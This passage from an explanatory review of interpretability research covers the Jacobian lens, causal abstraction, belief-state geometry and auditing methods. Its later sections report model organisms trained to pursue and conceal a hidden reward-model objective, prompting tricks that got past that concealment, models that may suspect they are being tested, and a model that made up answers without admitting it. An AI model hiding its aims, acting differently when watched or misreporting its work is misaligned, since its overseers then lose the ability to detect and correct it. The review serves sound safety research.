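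The substitute adds its own uncertainty. Šekrst and Geld object that a transcoder counts as faithful if its outputs match the original's, even though two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. The swap reduces this worry because the team read the answer from the original model, but the features they changed still belonged to the transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce appears in their graphs as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. Some indirect effects in a graph may not exist in the original model. Their experiments also hold activations in the earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees some of the agreement with the graph, so they give most weight to effects on the answer. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

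A substitute may not be necessary. Arora and colleagues traced the same kind of city-to-capital question through a model's own neurons and changed the model's answer by steering those neurons.

The swap leaves two questions open. The "California" features came from a run that ended in "Sacramento", so they might have contained part of the answer. And the label "the state whose capital is Austin" predicts the same results as the label "Texas". To tell the two labels apart, a researcher would need to ask the model about something other than capitals.

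### The Jacobian lens

A technique published in July 2026 made both questions easier to test. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It interprets an activation through the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text:

1. Let h be the activation at some layer, and h_final the activation at the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. The researchers calculate how much each number in h_final changes for a small change in each number in h. This table of rates is the Jacobian.
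2. They average it over many positions in 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix for the layer:

J = E [ ∂h_final / ∂h ]

3. A language model multiplies its final activation by a fixed matrix W to get a score for each token. The lens does the same with Jh:

token scores = W × J × h

(This leaves out a rescaling step before W.) The reading is the set of tokens with the highest scores. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J, so it treats an activation from the middle of the model as if it came from the end. It works well in late layers but poorly in early ones.

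The averaging separates a concept from the use that the model is making of it at the time. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which a small push along one direction changes the scores of two words:

| Context | Change in "spider" | Change in "8" |
|---|---|---|
| A question about the number of legs | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A description of a web | 0.8 | 0 |
| A story set in an old cellar | 0.6 | 0 |
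| **Average** | **0.5** | **0.3** |

The direction seems to mean "8" if we look only at the first context, but "spider" if we average its effects over many prompts. Few of a thousand prompts would be about legs, so the average effect on "8" would nearly disappear.

In the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens gives each token a direction in activation space. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activation and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swapping the unspoken concept for a random alternative produced the answer matching that alternative 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus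 4.5.

Swapping the concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. If the "ant" direction worked only because it contained some "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

To test whether a direction stands for more than one fact, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "France" direction with the "China" direction while the model answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Each answer changed to the one for China. A description like "the country whose capital is Paris" would not predict this unless it amounted to "France". Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Most failures occurred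 where the lens had found little of the original concept, so the model may have been representing it in some other way.

Another experiment is relevant to the concern that editing an NLA explanation to say "mouse" only makes the model more likely to write that word. Sonnet 4.5 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "night", and the lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme. Swapping the planned rhyme to "light" changed the end of the line from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, which a higher probability of writing "light" wouldn't explain by itself.

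The lens captures only a small part of an activation, but that part appears to be important for this kind of reasoning. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers found a direction for the unspoken concept without using the lens, then split it into a combination of at most 25 token directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers also kept the concept's token directions at their original values.

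However, a lens reading doesn't prove that the model is using the concept. On a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage or say whether the passage switched languages. Swapping the "Spanish" representation for "French" made the model say that the language was French and the author was Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so some other representation of the language must have guided the writing.

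The lens also covers only concepts that a single token can name, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the model. In safety tests, it sometimes showed words like "fake" and "fictional", which could mean that the model suspected a test. Removing those directions could make the model behave harmfully when it otherwise would not have, which is good evidence that the state affects what the model does. But mentioning a concept in a prompt can make it appear in the lens almost as strongly as telling the model to think about it, so "fictional" might reflect the subject of the text instead of a judgement about the situation. Swapping can't easily settle this, because there is no single answer like "Sacramento" that the model should give once it stops suspecting a test.

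### What a neuron adds

The Jacobian lens has also changed how researchers read individual neurons. The usual descriptions say what activates a neuron. In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron does to the rest of the model, which takes a very simple form:

contribution = a × w

Here a is the neuron's activation, a number that depends on the text, and w is a list of numbers that stays the same for every text. A researcher can apply the lens to w to see which words the neuron promotes.

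In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This helps explain why neurons looked so confusing when researchers described them by their inputs. The neuron that adds "John" for both a password-cracking program and a Gospel writer responds to unrelated texts but makes the same contribution to each. The finding applies only to single occasions. A neuron can still contribute different things at different times, because it adds the opposite of w when a is negative. And because the evidence comes through the lens, it doesn't show whether neurons also add things that no single word expresses.

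Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A neuron's interpretation may therefore be right even if switching off that neuron has no effect, because other neurons may make the same contribution. They also tested using neurons to steer a model's behaviour, and this worked about as well as trained methods.

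### Matching a network to an algorithm

The Dallas experiment tests a claim about a small algorithm that looks up the US state containing a city and then that state's capital. Causal abstraction is a general definition of when such a claim is true. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if its variables can be matched to parts of the network so that changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the matching part.

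A researcher can test this with an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the algorithm on Dallas but replaces the value "Texas" with "California", the value from a run on Oakland, so the algorithm outputs "Sacramento". The researcher then runs the network on Dallas, replaces the matching part of its activation with the same part from the network's run on Oakland, and checks whether the network also outputs "Sacramento". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

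The matching part doesn't have to be a set of neurons. Researchers use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates, and assign some of these coordinates to the variable. The new activation is

new h = φ⁻¹( variable's coordinates from φ(h_Oakland), other coordinates from φ(h_Dallas) )

The coordinates are neurons if φ leaves the activation unchanged, and directions in activation space if φ is linear. The definition allows φ to be any invertible function, however complicated, which is a serious problem.

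Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on φ, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer has a different activation for every possible input, that some activation at each layer can produce any given output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. Roughly, this works because φ can act as a lookup table. It can identify each input from its distinct activation, find the algorithm's answer and supply an activation that makes the network produce that answer, in which case φ performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

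The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do their task. In one task, a language model has to complete a text about two friends, Juana and Kristi, who have found a mango. The text ends with "Kristi gave it to", and the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm checks which of the two people is giving and outputs the other's name. Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps to match this algorithm to models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The match was perfect even for models with random, untrained connections, which can't do the task.

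These maps had partly memorised the names, and their accuracy was low on names that weren't in the training data. The theorem also guarantees only that a map exists, and training doesn't always find it. In another task, one of the three algorithms stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map the researchers tried.

The result doesn't directly undermine the evidence from the swaps in Claude. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the network agree with the algorithm, whereas Gurnee and colleagues calculated the "spider" and "ant" directions from general text, with no information about how many legs either animal has. Because the directions weren't fitted to the expected answers, they are much less likely to be the source of those answers.

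### Many explanations of one small network

Even very simple maps can leave several explanations standing. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence singles it out from its rivals. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are several ways to do this, such as

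(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The formulas always give the same answer, but they reach it through different intermediate steps, so they are different claims about what happens inside the network.

Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits, which are parts of the network that can do the task alone. They found 85 that never made a mistake, and the neurons in each could be interpreted as logical operations in about 536 ways on average. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. This gave 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for both algorithms. These counts exclude explanations that differ only in which neuron values stand for "true", the ambiguity that made the weather strings unreadable.

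As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation, and preferring the simplest didn't narrow them to one.

It's hard to say how far this carries over to language models. A network with two binary inputs can face only four cases, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. In a language model, researchers can test whether a state represents "Texas" with questions about the capital, largest city or neighbours of Texas. Networks that Méloux and colleagues trained on several logical tasks at once had fewer valid explanations, though the decrease levelled off after four tasks. But a large model also has far more places where a rival explanation could fit, and nobody can list them all.

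### Random controls and restricted maps

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues argue that the same problem makes false discoveries likely. They randomised the connections in BERT, an older language model, and ran 300 film-review sentences through it. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was favourable, and a probe could predict this better than chance. A standard correction for testing many patterns at once would probably remove the correlations, but the probe's result is harder to dismiss because even random connections preserve information about the words in a review.

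Their remedy is to treat an interpretation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network an explanation is supposed to answer, report how uncertain it is, and compare it with what the same method finds in suitable controls. Suppose a probe for some property is right 70% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. If probes on randomly connected copies of the network average 65%, training accounts for only 5 of the 20 points above guessing. If none of 99 random copies does as well as the trained network, those 5 points are unlikely to be due to luck.

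To answer other questions, a researcher can randomise a single block of layers, rotate the activations at random or use a partly trained copy of the model. A partly trained copy would have shown that the non-linear maps could match a model to the algorithm before it had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues' largest model began to learn the naming task after about 3,000 training steps, but their most complex map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training.

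Controls of this kind can show that a finding depends on what the network has learned, but they can't distinguish between two explanations that both depend on it. The salmon paper recommends a separate remedy for each cause of this ambiguity. With probes and similar methods, many functions fit the same data, so researchers should restrict which functions they allow. With interventions, a network often has several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the same behaviour, so researchers need more varied and more precisely targeted interventions. The questions about France are a small example of this.

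The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own ability much more closely than that of non-linear maps. It sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, though, so even linear maps may learn part of the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the restriction some support, reporting no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. Othello-GPT's representation of the board had seemed non-linear until researchers relabelled the squares. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do seem to use non-linear codes, and researchers who search mostly with linear tools will mostly find linear variables. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view but say they can't justify it formally. The restriction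 also does little to narrow the matches in the small logic network, which already used plain sets of neurons.

Some researchers reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it helps people to predict and control a model. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities and make the same predictions. The comparison works only if the rival explanations of a neural network always make the same predictions too. Two explanations may agree on every test so far but disagree about a situation that the model hasn't yet met, and those are often the situations an auditor most needs to predict. Anthropic's interpretability team has become more practical, though because of the demands of safety work and not because of these results. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to concentrate on fully understanding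 a model's mechanisms and now gives more attention to uses such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words.

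## Testing methods on models whose contents are known

To measure how often a method for finding misaligned behaviour is wrong, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer, and test models can provide them. Researchers count the method's hits and errors on a test model, then trust it to a similar degree on models they know less about. This assumes that the unknown states are similar enough to the known ones, and much of the recent evidence bears on that assumption.

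### Beliefs about a hidden state

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on strings generated by processes they had chosen. One process has three hidden states. At each step it has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others, and then it outputs a letter. State 1 outputs A 85% of the time and B or C 7.5% of the time each. State 2 favours B and state 3 favours C by the same percentages. The network is given only the letters, not the states.

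To predict the next letter as well as possible, a reader has to keep track of how probable each state is. These three probabilities are the reader's belief state. They start at one third each, and an A changes them to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. Suppose the next letter is B. The reader first allows for a possible move, which gives 0.7725, 0.11375 and 0.11375. Multiplying these by each state's chance of printing B (0.075, 0.85 and 0.075) and rescaling them to add up to one gives the new belief:

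| Letters so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| AA | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| AB | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| BA | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

In general, if η is the current belief and x the new letter,

new η = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

where row i and column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ hold the probability that a process in state i moves to state j and prints x.

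Three probabilities that add up to one can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new letter maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, so the points for all possible strings form a fractal. Shai and colleagues could calculate this fractal, called the belief-state geometry, without looking at the network. They then searched for a linear map from the network's 64-number activations to the three probabilities, and the mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal.

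A linear map from 64 numbers has a lot of freedom, so the experiment included checks that it couldn't produce the pattern from arbitrary data. With the beliefs shuffled among the strings, the best map put every point near the centre of the triangle. A map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%, and the pattern emerged gradually during training.

The result for this process is less surprising than the fractal makes it look, because the probability that the next letter is A equals 0.11 plus 0.66 times the belief in state 1. Anyone who knows the next-letter probabilities can therefore work out the belief, and any network that predicts well must contain equivalent information. A second process was a better test. It produces two random digits and then a third, which is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ. Whatever the first digit is, the second is equally likely to be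 0 or 1, but a reader must remember the first to predict the third. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much more closely than they matched distances between next-digit predictions (0.31), so the network had kept information that it would need only later. The full pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all the layers, so a method that reads one layer at a time could have missed it.

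These networks acquired their beliefs through ordinary training on text, and nobody planted them. A belief about a hidden state is also a reasonable, simple stand-in for a suspicion, since it is a graded judgement about something the text doesn't state. But the processes had only three to five states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues point out that a full belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than the activations, so a model could store only a compressed version. They add that researchers couldn't calculate the correct beliefs for comparison. They also didn't intervene on the beliefs to test whether the network uses them.

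Infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same strings, so the strings alone don't identify the process. Shai and colleagues argue that networks should learn beliefs about the smallest such process. They could fit their map because they had defined the process themselves.

### A model with a hidden objective

Researchers can also put specific content into a large model. In the best-known example, Marks and colleagues in 2025 trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a secret aim involving reward models, programs that score a language model's replies during training so that high-scoring replies become more likely. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model first trained on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice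 to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

The preferences left out of the second stage help test whether the model learned a general aim, because a model that had only picked up 47 habits would probably not act on the others. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and held back five preferences. When trained on pairs of better and worse replies, the rebuilt model acted on these five as well, which suggests that it had learned something like a general aim of pleasing reward models. A version trained only to imitate good replies generalised less well.

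Four human teams investigated the original model. Having it write the user's next message instead of its own sometimes got past its secrecy, as did having it finish a sentence about why "the assistant" was behaving strangely. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the first method revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. Both rates were close to zero on the rebuilt model, which they had trained harder against confessing.

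Human auditors also found the objective by looking at which sparse autoencoder features were active. Sheshadri and colleagues found a promising feature in their own model, using a dictionary trained on the ordinary version of Llama. The feature was active where the model acted on quite different preferences, and also on the invented documents. But in ordinary Llama, it was mostly active on chemistry and other technical text, with some machine learning, so a description based on such text would have given an auditor little reason to connect the feature with a hidden motive. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run an audit, and say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team.

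### Auditing it with an NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the original model to an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the earlier game. The auditor could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or a search of the training data. It won if its report established that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented biases of reward models, but not if the report only listed the behaviours.

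Earlier AI auditors had succeeded only when their sparse autoencoder was trained on the invented documents. In this test, both the sparse autoencoder and the NLA were trained only on general text. Anthropic reports that auditors with the NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data, while auditors without the NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's explanations of the reply mentioned known reward-model biases.

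The NLA also helped auditors who could search all the training data, but not those who could search only the first-stage documents. The latter tended to search for "reward model" and found the Oxford paper almost at once. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that auditors found, but it helped them connect the behaviours to a common cause.

An improvement from under 3% to 12% or more is substantial, but the conditions were favourable. The NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work on the same model had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained at a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned individual preferences but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The model had also learned about its motive from English documents that named it, so words for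 it already existed.

The third advantage is harder to assess. The verbalizer began as a copy of the model under study, so it too had learned about the Oxford paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the NLA drew out this hidden knowledge. That is a good way to win an audit, but the win rate doesn't show whether a mention of reward models came from the activation or from what the verbalizer had already learned.

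### Longer training and worse audits

Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and tracked their scores on several tests over 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. In two of the tests, the researchers had supplied the content themselves. One used models trained to hint at a secret word. In the other, they added a direction for one of 58 concepts to the activations and checked whether the explanation mentioned that concept. Another test asked Qwen to answer maths problems immediately with a number, and a judge looked for a plausible solution technique in the explanation. This is a weaker standard, since a plausible technique may not be the one the model used.

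Every score rose steeply in the first 100 rounds. The scores for secret words and added concepts kept rising for most of the remaining training, but the scores for maths and for inferring when a book was written fell, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful to an auditor may contribute little to the reconstruction, so further training replaces them with details that contribute more. Where a score is still rising, the NLA may not have finished learning to report what it is rewarded for. The reconstruction score does not show the decline, so someone without test cases would keep training. Even with test cases, the best stopping point would depend on the test.

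The tests also showed that the choice of layer matters in ordinary use. The NLA named six secret words more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on. Bazzani and Mossing therefore gave the verbalizer the activations from 28 layers at once. This improved its results on these words and on added concepts, and did little or no harm elsewhere.

Another test is closer to what auditors want to know. Qwen had to look up a fact or check a status with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases where it made up an answer without admitting it. Some explanations of the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1% of explanations from honest transcripts looked similar, so this is a real signal. However, the scores varied too much between training runs to compare one NLA with another. The researchers also knew only that the answer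 was invented, not whether Qwen represented it as invented, which is what the explanations were meant to show.

### Checking explanations by changing the prompt

Planting content requires retraining the model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, instead looked for odd behaviours that models already had and found their causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. When an AI investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently caused the error.

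Their system, CHIVE, finds such cases automatically:

1. It gives the model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviours.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways. After each edit, the model responds again, and another AI model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
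4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as the correct answers, rather than the explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. An item counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, which excludes borderline cases.

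They then asked whether interpretability tools help to predict these effects. A predictor model read the conversation and the claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also consult one tool up to five times. The score below, called AUROC, is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results cover 1,294 claims about Gemma:

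| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Changing the number of consultations or the amount of text covered made no difference with Opus as the predictor. The tools didn't help on Qwen3-8B either.

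The tools did change the predictors' answers, for better and worse. In one conversation, a user asked what goals Twitch streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA explanations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Without the NLA, it had leaned towards the right answer.

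NLA explanations usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker clues to a causal link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could work out from the conversation. The explanations could therefore be accurate without helping the predictor.

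Karvonen and colleagues say that the test is a proxy. Nobody needs an interpretability tool to answer its questions, because anyone who can run the model can edit the prompt and see what happens. The tools matter most where no such check exists, for example when an auditor wants to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. The proxy uses questions of the same form whose answers are known. Its value depends on how far the causes that prompt edits can isolate overlap with the ones auditors care about. Karvonen and colleagues also filtered out behaviours without a clear cause, and they didn't let the tools intervene on the model, since that would come close to running the experiment. As a result, nobody knows what the best possible score would be.

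They also question whether NLAs are needed to suggest hypotheses. They described four behaviours from the original NLA study, including the replies in the wrong language, to two older Claude models and asked for likely causes. For each behaviour, the models' first three guesses included the cause the NLA had pointed to at least 60% of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Still, if plausible hypotheses are this easy to produce, choosing between them matters more, and the tools didn't improve that.

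### Whether planted content resembles learned content

Activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders have each helped auditors find planted behaviour in at least some studies. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the methods succeeded because planted content stands out. An auditor can list the concepts active when the model begins its reply and flag those that appear nowhere in the conversation. This works for a secret word, but not when the cause of the model's behaviour is an ordinary part of the prompt. The contrast suggests that Karvonen and colleagues may be right, but the comparison is not clean because auditors in the auditing games are also answering a different question.

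Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested more directly whether planted content stands out. They studied 33 models that had been given extra training on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. Words linked to the average difference often named the subject of the extra training. Adding this difference to the model's activations made it write text similar to the training data, so a request for a joke might produce a baking manual. An AI investigator given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

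A model that represents cake even while reading about something else is a poor proxy for one that becomes suspicious at a particular point in a conversation. Minder and colleagues think this constant trace comes from overfitting to training examples that all share one theme. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, but sometimes made the model learn the planted content less well.

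In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that mixing in unrelated data isn't a dependable remedy. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours in two small models: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that the versions of each behaviour were about equally strong. Otherwise, an interpretability method might seem to read one version better only because the behaviour was more frequent. When they mixed in an equal proportion of unrelated data, activation oracles became substantially less accurate in two of eight comparisons, substantially more accurate in two and about the same in four.

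The training method had a large effect on the scores. Some models learned the behaviour from examples blended into the original training data, which is closer to how a real model might acquire one. These were usually among the hardest to interpret. Other models learned it by imitating the replies of a model that already had it. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% in the imitators. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training examples have an unnatural style that makes the planted behaviour easier to find, and that the imitators are never exposed to that style. Changing only how the training examples were produced was enough to change the scores for the same behaviour. The ranking of training methods also differed between behaviours and between models, so no standard correction can convert a score on planted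 content into one for learned content.

Some evidence supports using test models. Minder and colleagues cite several studies in which extra training mainly adjusts abilities a model already has, and a planted behaviour that reuses existing machinery should be stored much like an ordinary one. A dictionary trained on the unmodified Llama model had a feature that tracked the planted aim, which fits this. An NLA also helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain why Claude replied in the wrong language, a behaviour nobody had planted. But these individual successes don't give an error rate.

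Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models built in many different ways, including imitators, and reporting how strongly each model shows the planted behaviour. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), provides 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as opposition to AI regulation. Szablewski and colleagues note that *AuditBench* varies how the models are trained but doesn't match the strength of the behaviour across models. Their own models have only about a billion parameters and harmless behaviours, so the differences may not be the same size in large models.

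Even a moderate difference would change what an auditor should conclude. Suppose a method detects a suspicion in 80% of the test cases that contain one and gives a false alarm in 5% of the others. If one real conversation in ten contains a suspicion, an alarm is correct 64% of the time, and a conversation without an alarm still has a 2.3% chance of containing one. Now suppose the method detects only 32% of natural suspicions, about the same proportional drop as Szablewski and colleagues found for imitators. An alarm is then correct only 42% of the time, and a conversation without one has a 7.4% chance of containing a suspicion. Both calculations also assume that one conversation in ten contains a suspicion. Test models can't be used to estimate that rate, because it depends on how often real models have suspicions.

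## What would make an interpretation correct

A researcher who has planted a belief in a model knows what would count as finding it. For a state that arose in ordinary training, an interpretation can be right or wrong only if there is a fact about what the state means, and philosophers disagree about what kind of fact that is. Suppose a language model trained only on text has a direction in its activation space that is active on sentences about Paris, and a researcher labels it "Paris". This is much simpler than labelling a suspicion, because anyone can look up the city. Even so, philosophers hold at least four views of what would make the label correct.

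### The octopus and the coconut

On the first view, nothing would make an interpretation correct, because text alone can't give a state any meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) considered programs that manipulate symbols purely by their shapes, and asked how the symbols' meanings could be intrinsic to such a system "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He proposed connecting the symbols to representations that come from the senses. Some of these preserve the shape of an object as the system perceives it, and others pick out the features that sort objects into categories.

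Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply a similar worry to language models. Two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus that has never been on land taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers one of them, posing as the other. It may keep the conversation going, but it couldn't pick out a coconut. It knows which words occur with "coconut", but it doesn't know what "coconut" or any of those words stand for.

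Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail to answer questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version the castaways might never notice the switch. Bender and Koller's prediction has held up poorly, but their claim about meaning doesn't depend on it. They define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and an octopus could give perfect answers without having learned that relation.

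### What a perfect learner could get from text

Bender and Koller made a parallel argument about programming languages, which is easier to test mathematically. It concerns whether someone who had read a great deal of code, but had never seen any of it run, could work out what it does. Assertions might help, such as "x = 3; assert x == 3", because they state that two expressions have the same value. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a perfect learner could work out from assertions like these.

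Write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of an expression e in a context κ, which is the text around it. The learner may ask about any two expressions in any context, and it always gets a correct answer:

A(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

The first program has to build a representation of each expression from the answers to its questions. It succeeds, or "emulates" the language, if a second program that can't ask questions can always tell from two representations and a context whether the expressions have the same value in that context.

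Merrill and colleagues first proved that this is possible for languages they call strongly transparent, in which an expression has the same value wherever it is valid. Arithmetic is an example, since 2+6 is 8 in any sum. The learner goes through all strings in a fixed order until it reaches one that equals the expression, and uses that string's place in the order as the representation, so 2+6 and 3+5 get the same number.

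The second theorem is about languages where the value can depend on context. Imagine a family of languages that are all like Python except for a symbol M. In each language M has a fixed value, which may be any whole number or infinity, and the learner doesn't know which. Programs in these languages define a function, leq(), that checks whether some number n is less than M. No learner can emulate every language in this family:

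1. Suppose that M is infinite. Then leq() is true for every n, so whenever the learner asks whether leq() equals True, the answer is yes.
2. The learner has to stop asking at some point. Say that the largest n it has asked about is 1,000.
3. If M were 1,001, every answer so far would have been the same, so the learner would have built the same representations.
4. But for n = 1,001, leq() is true in the first language and false in the second. The same representations can't be right for both.

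This depends on strict assumptions. The learner isn't allowed a single mistake, and n can be as large as we like. If n could be at most a million, the learner could find out all it needs to know about M with about twenty well-chosen questions. The values also depend only on the surrounding text, whereas the truth of "it is raining" depends on the weather. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder, if anything. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports that real language models also became much worse at emulating meaning when a language wasn't transparent.

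The positive theorem is also limited, and its limitation matters more for interpretation. Emulation requires only that the learner gets the equalities right. A learner that has learned arithmetic gives 2+6 and 8 the same value, but it represents that value only as a position in a list, and any other numbering would have worked as well. Similarly, the researcher could read and flip the state for the last symbol in the weather strings without knowing which symbol meant wet.

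### Meaning as conceptual role

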